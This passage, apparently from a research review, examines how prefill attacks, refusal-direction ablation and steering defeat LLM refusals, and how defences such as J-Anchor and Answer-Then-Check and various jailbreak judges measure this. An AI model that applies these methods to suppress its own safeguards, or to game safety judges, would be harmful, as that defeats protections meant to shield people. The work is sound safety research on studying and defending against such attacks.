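Something in the chat model might be actively suppressing its refusal under the prefill, and the cut might release that refusal. Kwon tested this idea by measuring harmful content in the output of the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusal to release.

Blocking early attention to the prefill reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, blocking reduced harmful content from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% under the control. Both drops are at least as large as the one in the chat model.

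Given this control, much of the prefill's effect on a chat model is probably ordinary text continuation. A language model tends to continue the text it is given, so a forced opening can keep a harmful answer going without defeating any safety mechanism. Qi and colleagues found that the same tendency makes base models refuse when their answers are forced to begin with an apology.

Both models show the same dependence, so safety training isn't needed for the effect, but it could still add something in the chat model. Kwon looked for this by tracking the probability that the compliant continuation lost after the cut. In the chat model, words that open a refusal gained probability equal to 24% of that loss, compared with 3% in the base model. Safety training had evidently added some tendency to refuse. Kwon acknowledges that the measurement doesn't show whether the cut released a suppressed refusal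 or left refusing as the next most likely thing to write.

Kwon also traced the prefill's influence through the early MLP steps. The experiment gave these steps the inputs they would have had without attention to the prefill and changed nothing else. This lowered the probability of the compliant text by 21 percentage points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 points for matched controls. Hardly any of the lost probability went to refusal words, so the prefill's influence through these steps also looks like ordinary continuation.

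Blocking early attention to the prefill does not restore refusals in every model. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, it eliminated the harmful content that Kwon's automatic score could detect, but the refusal rate was 20%, slightly below the 24% without blocking.

The base-model result also makes it more likely that an ablated model's later sentences follow from its opening words. An experimenter could test this by ablating the direction only over the prompt and the first few tokens of the reply. If the harmful answers continued as before, most of each answer wouldn't depend directly on the ablation.

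### Why readings at forced tokens can mislead

One way to try to track refusal during an attack is to measure a signal at each token. Kwon measured how far the activation at the start of generation pointed along the harm direction. The value was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 after the prefill "Sure, here is", so the attack appeared to remove most of the signal.

Results from two harmless openings show why that conclusion is unreliable. When Kwon forced responses to the same harmful requests to begin with "Here's a fun fact:", the value fell further, to −0.82. With "Sure, here is a poem about", it was −0.11. Both values were lower than the attack's, although neither opening begins to answer a harmful request.

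The residual stream at each position reflects the local text as well as refusal. After "here is", much of the vector relates to what might follow those words. The vector at the end of the assistant header comes from a different token in a different position, so the difference between the two vectors reflects the tokens as much as refusal.

Kwon's control is imperfect because the harmless openings also reduced refusals, to between 0% and 7%. Low readings and missing refusals occurred together every time. The control still shows that a low reading can't identify an attack, and that the size of the drop doesn't measure how much refusal the attack removed.

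The same problem affects the refusal-state erosion that Yang and colleagues reported, in which refusal fades faster than recognition of harm as forced tokens accumulate. They dealt with part of it through calibration. At each token they computed the cosine $c$ between the activation and an axis built from refusal or harm words, and converted it to

$$z = \frac{c - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for 500 harmless prompts with ordinary replies, so a score of 0 is typical of a harmless conversation. The header and the reply have separate values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which removes the general difference between those positions.

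Calibrating against average replies doesn't remove the effect of particular words. A promise of step-by-step instructions isn't an average reply, and it may have a low refusal score after any request. A long prefill full of harmful detail could also keep the harm score high by itself, even if the model no longer represented the request. One check is to force the same tokens after a harmless request and subtract one curve from the other. Until someone does this, it is plausible that refusal fades faster, but the curves alone don't establish it.

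### Restoring refusal during the attack

Yang and colleagues also intervened, which gives stronger evidence than the curves. Their defence, J-Anchor, measures the harm and refusal scores in the assistant header, before any forced token. If the scores are high enough, it raises the refusal components whenever they fall below a target, both in the prefill and in the text the model writes after it.

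The table shows attack success rates on StrongREJECT after a fixed opening that promised detailed instructions. The second row gives results for a comparison method that adds one refusal direction at one layer, similar to Arditi and colleagues' activation addition.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 82.7% | 77.3% | 67.7% |
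| One refusal direction added | 42.8% | 85.6% | 82.8% | 5.8% |
| J-Anchor's rule, random directions | 49.5% | 0.3% | 45.4% | 34.5% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.8% |

The second row is the study's most direct combination of prefilling and activation addition. Adding the direction made Gemma 4 refuse 80% of XSTest's harmless questions when there was no prefill, but it did not reduce harmful answers when there was one. A direction can thus cause refusals when the model starts its own answer and still fail when the opening is forced. Qwen3-8B was an exception. Yang and colleagues used half the standard strength because the full strength caused too many refusals of harmless requests, so a larger addition might have done better against the attack.

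J-Anchor worked far better. With 500 forced tokens, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT was at most 0.3% in three of the models and 11.5% in Qwen3-8B. The refusal rate for harmless requests stayed fairly close to normal, partly because the method doesn't intervene when a request's header scores are low.

However, the method does more than restore refusal to its original level. Its target is two or three times the larger of the two header scores. If the header has a refusal score of 1.5 and a harm score of 2, a factor of three gives a target of 6, which is four times the model's refusal score before the attack. Success at that strength shows that a strong enough push towards refusal can overcome a prefill, but not that the attack worked because the original 1.5 had faded. Restoring exactly the original level would be a better test of that claim.

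In Gemma 4, random directions stopped the attack as well as J-Anchor did, so the result for that model isn't evidence that refusal plays a special role. In the other three models, random directions achieved between about a quarter and half of J-Anchor's reduction in attack success. The attack success rate counts only harmful answers, so garbled text looks like a successful defence. The collapsed replies Dang and Ngo reported are a reason to check for garbled text before concluding that Gemma 4 refused.

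### Asking a model whether it meant its reply

Another way to combine the tests is to prefill a reply, let the model finish it, and then ask the model about it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, researchers at KAIST did this with ten open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, asking each one, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

They sorted the answers into those that claimed the reply as intended and those that disowned it. Some models claim nearly everything, so they also asked about replies written without a prefill and computed a *recognition gap*:

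$$\Delta = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{no prefill}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{prefill}).$$

On requests where the prefill changed whether the reply was safe, the models claimed an average of 25.3% of prefilled replies as their own. The rate ranged from 5.9% for Qwen3-4B to 77.1% for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, claiming 86.8% of its ordinary replies and 12.7% of its prefilled ones.

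A reply could count as "claimed" even if the model never directly said it was intentional. Across all the requests, direct statements of intent made up 3.3% of the Llama models' claims about prefilled replies, 10.6% of Qwen's and none of Gemma's. Qwen's claims most often restated the model's ethical principles. The average is therefore not the share of harmful replies that models openly stood by.

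A large gap doesn't mean that a model detected the prefill either. After a refusal, "I meant it" is a natural answer, and after harmful instructions an apology is natural, whoever wrote the opening. The researchers checked this with forced openings of similar length on harmless, unrelated subjects. The gap vanished in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which suggests that these models were reacting to harmful content. In Gemma-3-27B it grew from 13.1 to 34.2 percentage points. Some of that may come from recognizing text that didn't belong, though an irrelevant passage about photosynthesis would look like an accident to any reader. (Whether models notice prefills in safety evaluations is a separate matter.)

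The researchers then removed the refusal direction. The table gives the gap in percentage points on all 1,085 requests, with the average for ten random directions in the last column.

| Model | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6 | −0.1 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.1 | −1.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.8 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.1 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
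| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 2.4 | 17.6 |

Removing the refusal direction closed the gap almost completely in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the share of prefilled replies that the model claimed rose from 28.6% to 60.6%, level with the share for ordinary replies. The KAIST researchers conclude that the models' self-reports depend largely on the refusal mechanism.

A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that ablation also stops a model from refusing in the first place. If the ablated model wrote its own ordinary replies, as the set-up implies, many of those were harmful answers too. The follow-up question then came after similar text in both conditions, so the gap would shrink even if ablation didn't change how the model judged its replies. Showing the ablated model the unmodified model's conversations would separate the two effects.

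A further difficulty is that ablating random directions narrowed the gap in four of the five models, and in Qwen3-14B closed it. After random ablation, that model claimed 87.6% of its prefilled replies, up from 42.1%, and 84.8% of its ordinary ones. Removing one random direction out of thousands should change a model very little, and scores on general-knowledge questions barely moved, so the answers to this follow-up question must be easy to change. Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which random ablation left the gap in place while ablating the refusal direction closed most of it. However, no candidate direction for the Gemma models met the usual limit on side effects.

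The wording of the question mattered at least as much. When the researchers asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the reply, the Qwen models with 8 billion or more parameters almost always answered no, with or without a prefill. A model can therefore say that a reply was unintended and also deny that anyone interfered with it.

All three training methods the researchers tried widened the recognition gap in every model they trained that had 8 billion parameters or more. This effect didn't carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more likely to comply with a harmful prefill, by up to 28.6 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B, even though it rewarded only the answer to the follow-up question.

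## When does a model that reasons first settle on refusing?

Most of the experiments so far treat the first token a model writes as the start of its answer. A reasoning model first writes a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning marked off by special tokens, and then the answer. It could settle on refusing before the chain of thought begins, during it, or when moving from it to the answer.

A tester can place a prefill at the start of the chain of thought, partway through it, or at the start of the answer that follows it. A prefill can also close the chain of thought while it is empty, which removes the reasoning. Prefill depth therefore means little for a reasoning model unless the tester also reports where the prefilled tokens went.

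Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point at which four open models decide whether to refuse. Three learned to reason by distillation, which means imitating text from a larger model. One of these was Qwen3-8B. The other two, based on Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, imitated about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1 and had no documented safety training of their own. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, went through reinforcement learning that included *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to recall safety policies and apply them in its chain of thought.

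### Answers with and without a fixed trace

The researchers took 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five benchmarks. For their first experiment they added 500 borderline ones, because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the others. Each model wrote five chains of thought, or *traces*, per request and then five answers per trace. A judge model scored each answer as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2},$$

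where refusal is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal therefore scores 0 and a detailed harmful answer scores close to 1.

Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate how the outcome can depend on the reasoning trace as well as the request. In their example, one request has two traces. Every answer after the first trace scores 0, and every answer after the second scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 over all the answers but 0 within each trace, so the trace accounts for all of the variation.

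The table gives the averages over all requests.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, request fixed | Standard deviation, request and trace fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Holding the reasoning trace fixed roughly halved the spread in the DeepSeek distillations, but part of that drop is an artefact of averaging standard deviations over small groups. Suppose five traces have five answers each, and one of the 25 answers scores 1 by chance while the rest score 0. The standard deviation over all 25 answers is 0.196. Within traces, it is 0.4 for one trace and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.08. The spread therefore appears to fall by more than half even though the trace had no effect. Averaging variances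 instead would avoid most of this problem, because 83% of the variance in this example is within traces.

The fall in GPT-OSS-20B is too large to come from this artefact, and every model had some requests close to the two-trace example. For one request to the distilled Llama, two of the five traces always led to a harmful answer and the other three always led to a refusal. If traces made no difference and each answer had a 40% chance of being harmful, the chance that all five answers would agree within every trace would be about five in a million.

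For such requests the text of the trace clearly affects the outcome, since nothing else differs systematically between the groups of answers. But the first few words of a trace could determine the outcome, with the rest only elaborating on it, so this effect doesn't mean that the outcome depended on reasoning throughout the trace.

### Resampling sentence by sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence to find where in a trace it is settled whether the model will refuse. The model then wrote the rest of the trace and a new answer ten times from each cut. If it refuses in some of the ten answers and not in others, the outcome is not yet settled at that sentence.

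They ran this on the distilled Llama and GPT-OSS-20B, using 32 requests for each model where refusal depended heavily on the reasoning trace. For each request, the standard deviation of refusal had to be at least 0.43 across all answers, which requires the model to refuse in at least about a quarter of them and comply in at least about a quarter. It had to be at most 0.03 among answers that followed the same trace.

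In the distilled Llama, disagreement dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it declined gradually. The individual GPT-OSS-20B traces that the researchers plotted also shifted more gradually, which suggests that the gradual average doesn't come only from traces settling abruptly at different places.

These results apply to unusual requests. GPT-OSS-20B's standard deviation averaged only 0.045, so at most about a tenth of its requests can have reached 0.43. For the others, the outcome hardly varied from one trace to the next, so the method can't locate the decision.

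The selection also gave the two models different requests. The examples listed for the distilled Llama are mostly requests for help with fraud or disinformation, while those for GPT-OSS-20B include a social media post arguing against surrogacy. A model may take longer to decide whether to refuse a borderline request. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation teaches a model the form of deliberation without its full function, which is plausible, but they acknowledge that the two models also differ in size. Running both models on the same requests would at least remove the difference in requests.

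### Prefilling the first thought

The researchers then used opening sentences from the distilled Llama's own traces as prefills and generated 15 continuations from each. For one request about a financial crime, the average score was 0.98 when the opening presented the question as something the writer was trying to work out, and 0.00 when it reported someone asking the same question. Both openings restated the request in similar words, and neither stated whether the model would help.

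The distilled Qwen, which had the same teacher, scored 1.00 and 0.13 after the same two sentences. Across the six requests with published openings, openings that mentioned a user, a question or a query scored at most 0.11 on the distilled Llama. Openings that took up the task directly scored between 0.18 and 0.99, and a slight rewording of one lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.48.

This resembles shallow alignment, except that the fragile opening is at the start of the reasoning. If the first sentence is about someone's question, the model probably goes on to assess the question, and if it starts on the task, the model probably goes on to carry it out. Unlike in an ordinary prefill attack, the model writes both kinds of opening itself. For the 32 selected requests, openings with opposite outcomes are common, so the ordinary refusal rate averages over runs in which refusal is close to random.

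A reasoning prefill is therefore hard to standardize. Two testers could choose openings that look interchangeable and get refusal rates near 0% and 100% from the same model. Sampling many openings from the model's own reasoning traces and reporting the spread in refusal rates would be more informative than testing any single opening.

### Predicting the outcome before the reasoning

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning trace in Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The probe predicted with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 whether the final answer would be a refusal. The identity of that first token predicted almost nothing, and the signal rose sharply over the last few tokens of the prompt.

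The two results are compatible because one concerns differences between requests and the other concerns differences between traces for the same request. Ri and colleagues generated one answer per request for the probe, so it had to tell requests apart. It could do that very well and still be unable to predict which of five traces for the same request would end in refusal. Most requests have a predictable outcome, but Yamaguchi and colleagues chose requests that don't. The two senses of commitment also differ, because an outcome that is predictable at the first token can still change when someone forces the opening sentence.

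Ri and colleagues also measured how quickly the outcome settles. They cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight answers from each cut. Their measure of disagreement is $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the eight answers that are refusals. It is 0 for a unanimous result, 0.44 for a seven-to-one split and 1 for an even split. In all four models, the average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the trace.

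They conclude that later thinking rarely changes the outcome. However, their measure of disagreement would also be zero if all eight answers were refusals at 20% of the trace and all eight were compliant at 100%. If the model answered directly from the shortened trace, as the description suggests, low disagreement shows that it had a clear answer at each point, but not that the answer stayed the same from one point to the next. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoid this problem by having the model finish the trace each time.

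Ri and colleagues made a more direct comparison by sampling 32 answers per request with reasoning and 32 without. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. The changes were not clearly improvements, because reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests and tended to make the other three models comply more with both.

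The traces often look more deliberative than one would expect from these numbers. Ri and colleagues found passages where the text switched from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse, and sampled 100 answers from just before and just after each switch. In about 74% of cases, at least 95% of the answers before the switch already agreed.

### Ablation in reasoning models

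Yamaguchi and colleagues computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the tokens of the trace. The two had low cosine similarity. Ablating either one at every layer and token made the models refuse far fewer of 487 held-out requests:

| Model | Unmodified | End-of-prompt direction removed | Trace direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
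| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

Yamaguchi and colleagues nevertheless call ablation less reliable than in models without reasoning, where it removed nearly all refusals. In the table, a request counts as refused when its mean score over repeated attempts is below 0.4, so a request can leave the count even if the model still refuses it half the time. On 24 requests that all four models normally refused, mean scores after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89, and four of the eight combinations of model and direction scored below 0.6. Some of the low scores came from broken output, because each unfinished trace scored 0. With the end-of-prompt direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish 39.9% of its traces, sometimes because it repeated itself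 endlessly.

Removing the trace direction also made the models worse at harmless reasoning. Their scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning puzzles typically fell by 5% to 30% in relative terms. Arditi and colleagues had found an average loss of less than one percentage point in models without reasoning, but mostly on easier tests with short answers. Some of the difference may come from the tests, because a small disturbance can accumulate over thousands of tokens of reasoning. The study does not report a control that removes a random direction, which would show how much of the loss is specific to the trace direction.

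These side effects make it harder to infer from a compliant answer that ablation removed a refusal. A model that reasons less well may misjudge the request or lose track of its own objections. Something similar appears in the published traces, where several ablated models still wrote that the request was illegal or dangerous. GPT-OSS-20B then supposed that the user might be a researcher or a novelist, and answered on that basis. In such a case, the model seems to have found a reason to answer rather than lost the ability to refuse.

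### Separating the activations from the trace

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of editing activations from the effect of the altered reasoning trace. They used the DeepSeek-distilled Llama and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered the model away from refusal by subtracting a multiple of the refusal direction at one layer, rather than ablating the direction.

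| Steering during the answer | Trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written under steering | 94% |
| No | Written under steering | 48% |

With the original trace in place, steering changed fewer than half of the refusals. The last row is the most informative because nobody edited the activations during the answer. The model complied with 48 requests just because its context contained a trace it had written under steering, which was in effect a long reasoning prefill.

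Steering the answer and replacing the trace, each on its own, can account for at most 87 of the 94 requests (39 plus 48), so at least 7 needed both. Ordinary ablation also mixes these two effects, and repeating the swap with ablation would show how much each contributes.

Yang, Meier and colleagues also conclude from the 70% figure that the original trace reinforces refusal. This is likely, but they don't report how often the model complied with no trace and no steering. If removing the trace alone causes some compliance, the 70% overstates the effect of steering. To judge compliance, they used a version of Llama Guard that agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 answers. Llama Guard can mistake garbled text for harmful answers, so a check for coherence would make the higher figures more convincing.

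### Checking a draft before replying

If the outcome depends on how the reasoning begins, training could make the model decide later, when it has more evidence. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called *Answer-Then-Check*. The model first summarizes the answer it would give, harmful or not, in one to five sentences. It then compares the summary with a safety policy and writes an answer or a refusal. The summary gives the model better evidence than the request alone, because a disguised request may look innocent when the answer to it doesn't.

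The method also gives the model a regular place to refuse after harmful text, which ordinary safety training does not. Inserting an assistant header had a similar effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, without any training.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 80,000 examples. For Llama, the share of replies that Llama Guard rated safe rose from 50% to 90% across plain requests and seven kinds of disguised versions. Llama also answered 97.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 93.6%.

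They then tested the trained Llama with a prefill that contained the usual opening of the check and an empty summary, so the model had no draft to examine.

| Requests | Safe replies | Safe replies with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Disguised by PAIR | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Disguised by PAP | 96.8% | 95.9% |
| Disguised by DeepInception | 99.4% | 97.8% |

PAIR, PAP and DeepInception rewrite a request to hide its purpose. The average fell only from 96.3% to 92.7%. The largest drop came with PAIR, where the draft probably matters most because the request reveals so little of its purpose.

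This is a mild test, and not a prefill attack in the usual sense, because the forced text didn't contain the start of a compliant answer. Cao and colleagues appended it to the prompt, apparently in the user's turn, since they suggest filtering user messages for the special tokens. They also tested only their own model this way, so the claim that it remains the best rests on comparing its results under attack with those of rivals that faced no prefill. Harder tests would force a harmful draft followed by a verdict that it is safe, or a compliant opening after the check has ended. In ShallowDefend, short harmful prefills after a forced REFUSE label defeated the untrained models, so a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a refusal.

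The check can also fail without a prefill. For 8.0% of the requests disguised by PAIR, the model wrote a harmful summary and then judged it safe. Some of the other requests produced harmless summaries, so the error rate on harmful summaries alone must be higher.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) takes the opposite approach and trains models of 4 to 14 billion parameters to decide before they reason. It reports that the trained models refuse harmful requests at a high rate and wrongly refuse fewer requests than with a rival method, though they still wrongly refuse some. An early decision should depend less on how the first thought is worded, but it can't account for harm that becomes visible only in a draft.

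There is little evidence from larger reasoning models. Cao and colleagues instructed the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini to consider safety policy while reasoning. Their replies to disguised requests were safe 76% and 80% of the time, respectively, compared with 93% for the small trained Llama. That comparison didn't force tokens or edit activations. The trace experiments used models with at most 20 billion parameters. Outsiders can't easily repeat them on closed models because, as Yang, Meier and colleagues note, those models don't show their unaltered reasoning.

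## How much does the result depend on how the test is run and scored?

A refusal rate depends on the model, how the tester generated the replies, and what judged them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. It succeeded 96.0% of the time under one scoring method and 2.7% under another. Their study didn't cover prefilling or ablation, but researchers score those tests with the same kinds of judge.

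### What the judges count

A phrase matcher looks for stock refusals such as "I cannot" and counts a reply without one as a success for the attack. Early versions, which Mu (2026) describes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, only check how the reply begins. Nguyen and colleagues' version searches the whole reply. Phrase matching takes almost no computation, so it suits very large experiments. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it as the main measure for about 215,000 replies and also reports results from a model judge.

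A safety classifier is a model trained to label replies. The HarmBench classifier, for example, takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a reply as input, and labels whether the reply is an instance of that behaviour.

Graded scoring also measures how useful the reply would be. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced StrongREJECT, a set of requests with a scoring method meant to catch replies that comply in form but contain nothing harmful. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. As in Yamaguchi and colleagues' score for reasoning models, a refusal scores 0, and any other reply gets the average of its two ratings, rescaled to 0–1. Ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, and a reply rated 1 on both scales scores 0 even if the model didn't refuse.

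The methods mostly agree about plain refusals and plain answers. Their rules imply different results for other replies:

| Reply | Refusal phrase at the start | Refusal phrase anywhere | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, then "I can't continue" | Success | Refusal | 0 if the judge calls it a refusal, otherwise high |
| Harmful answer with "I cannot recommend this" in the middle | Success | Refusal | High |
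| Incoherent text | Success | Success | Near 0 |
| Deflection without a stock phrase | Success | Success | Near 0 |

The late refusal in the first row is the hardest to score, because the model refused but only after giving the attacker harmful text. Models trained to refuse in the middle of a reply produce such cases by design. A tester can record how much harmful text came before the refusal instead of forcing these cases into one category.

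In a prefill test, the judge might treat the prefilled words as part of the model's reply. A matcher that checks only the beginning of the reply would then find "Sure, here is" every time and never count a refusal. If the prefill is long and harmful, a classifier could label the reply harmful because of text the tester supplied.

### How much the judges disagree

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. They compared phrase matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a version of StrongREJECT with Qwen3-30B as the judge. The table gives attack success rates over the three models.

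| Attack | Phrase matching | Classifier | Graded scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

In 31 of its 50 final replies, Vicuna just translated the request back into English, which explains the translation result. These replies contain no refusal phrases, but they don't answer the request.

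The other rows show that no fixed correction would convert one score into another. The classifier counted far more successes than graded scoring for translation, but none for DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction. Phrase matching isn't always the most lenient method either. With PAP on Vicuna, it counted 92% of requests as successes and graded scoring counted 100%, presumably because some harmful answers contained a refusal phrase.

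Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels, so their comparison shows how much the judges disagreed but not which was right. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) provides a small check against 100 replies labelled by three experts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority label 92% of the time and a keyword judge 62% of the time. Both missed 13.2% of the harmful replies, but the keyword judge also marked 53.2% of the harmless ones as successes, compared with 4.8% for GPT-4. These rates imply that the experts labelled 38 replies harmful, a success rate of 38%, while the keyword judge would have given 66% and GPT-4 36%.

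The StrongREJECT results suggest that string matching overestimates the success of some attacks more than others, which makes it unreliable even for comparing them. It overestimated success by an average of 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.394).

Better judges are available. Mu compared six of them with human labels. On 400 replies that included refusals, StrongREJECT's rubric was 89.5% accurate and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES, which divides a request into weighted sub-questions, was the most accurate at 92.3%.

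Accuracy can be misleading when successes are rare, as they should be for a robust model. Mu's other dataset had 330 replies, none of them explicit refusals, and only 73 were successful attacks. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on this dataset, but a judge that marked every attack as a failure would have been 78% accurate. Only 64.7% of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge marked as successes were successful attacks.

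None of these replies came from an ablated model. Ablation can make a model produce garbled text, and in Dang and Ngo's experiments, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier disagreed almost completely on such text. A judge's published accuracy is therefore a weak guide to its accuracy on ablated models, and testers would do better to label a sample of replies from their own tests by hand.

### Window and decoding

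Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the 50 tokens after a prefill. Foo and Lee (2026) generated up to 512 tokens per reply in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*.

Suppose that after some prefill, a model refuses within the first 50 tokens in 30% of replies, and between the 50th and 512th tokens in another 20%. Scoring only the first 50 tokens gives a refusal rate of 30%, while scoring the first 512 tokens of the same replies gives 50%, so the shorter window makes refusal look weaker than it is.

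A longer window can count refusals that come too late to protect anyone, such as one that follows 400 tokens of instructions. It also makes a phrase matcher more likely to count an incidental "I cannot" as a refusal. A short window can miss harm by cutting the reply off before the harmful part. Reporting where each refusal begins would let readers apply their own cut-off.

Testers also choose how the model picks tokens. Greedy decoding, which Foo and Lee used, always takes the most probable token, so each request has one fixed reply. Sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose that for every request, the first free token after a prefill starts a refusal with probability 0.4 and an answer with probability 0.6. Sampling would then give a refusal rate of about 40%, while greedy decoding would give 0%. Estimating $R(k)$ for a single request requires sampling because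 $R(k)$ is a probability.

With several samples per request, the tester has to combine them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* used a temperature of 0.7 and up to 256 tokens, sampled each open-ended question 8 or 10 times, and grouped the questions by how often the model refused. Many attack studies instead count a request as broken if any reply succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

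$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$, this is 1% for one attempt and 63% for 100.

Sampling more replies per request can greatly raise the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B the 50 plain requests, with no attack, 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. With one reply per request, the success rate had been 0% under both phrase matching and graded scoring. With 100 replies, it was 100% under phrase matching and 50% under graded scoring. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and choosing the best of 100 gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. Even so, the graded result suggests that a model that refuses every request once may not refuse them every time. A prefill attack that succeeds in one of 100 samples should therefore be compared with 100 samples without a prefill.

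### Scoring only the first token

Some studies look at the probabilities for the first token instead of generating replies. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this can work. In Llama 3 8B, "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", with a probability of 0.26.

The proxy is also fairly accurate for individual replies. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, 99.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. But the other replies outnumbered refusals about nine to one, so roughly one in eight replies that began with "I" was not a refusal.

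Foo and Lee used a broader measure to study models that take speech as input. Before running any interventions, they chose one list of refusing openings, such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and one of complying openings, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". They calculated the margin between the model's scores for the two lists at the first token of the reply, using the formula that Weng and colleagues applied to intermediate activations. A positive margin favours refusal.

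In one study, researchers turned 588 harmful requests and 588 matched harmless ones into synthetic speech, computed a refusal direction at each layer they tested, and measured how much ablating it at that layer alone changed the margin. To check whether the direction generalized, they measured the effect on categories of harm they hadn't used to compute it.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablation at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10, while ablating random directions changed it by at most 0.02. A stricter control used directions computed from two groups of harmless requests, which have similar structure but no contrast in harm. Ablating these directions changed the margin by 0.47 on average and 1.89 at most.

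A larger problem was that the harmful requests were naturally worded commands, while the harmless ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, about the same as the largest effect in the stricter control. Much of the original result may therefore reflect how the requests were phrased, which testing random directions could not have revealed.

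Foo and Lee also tested whether a lower margin led to harmful answers:

| Model | Margin before ablation | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |

The change in margin was similar in all four models, but the share of replies affected ranged from none to three quarters. Differences in the starting margin probably explain part of this. Subtracting the change from the starting margin leaves Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral slightly below zero and the other two models well above it. These results are approximate because the starting margins and the changes come from separate runs.

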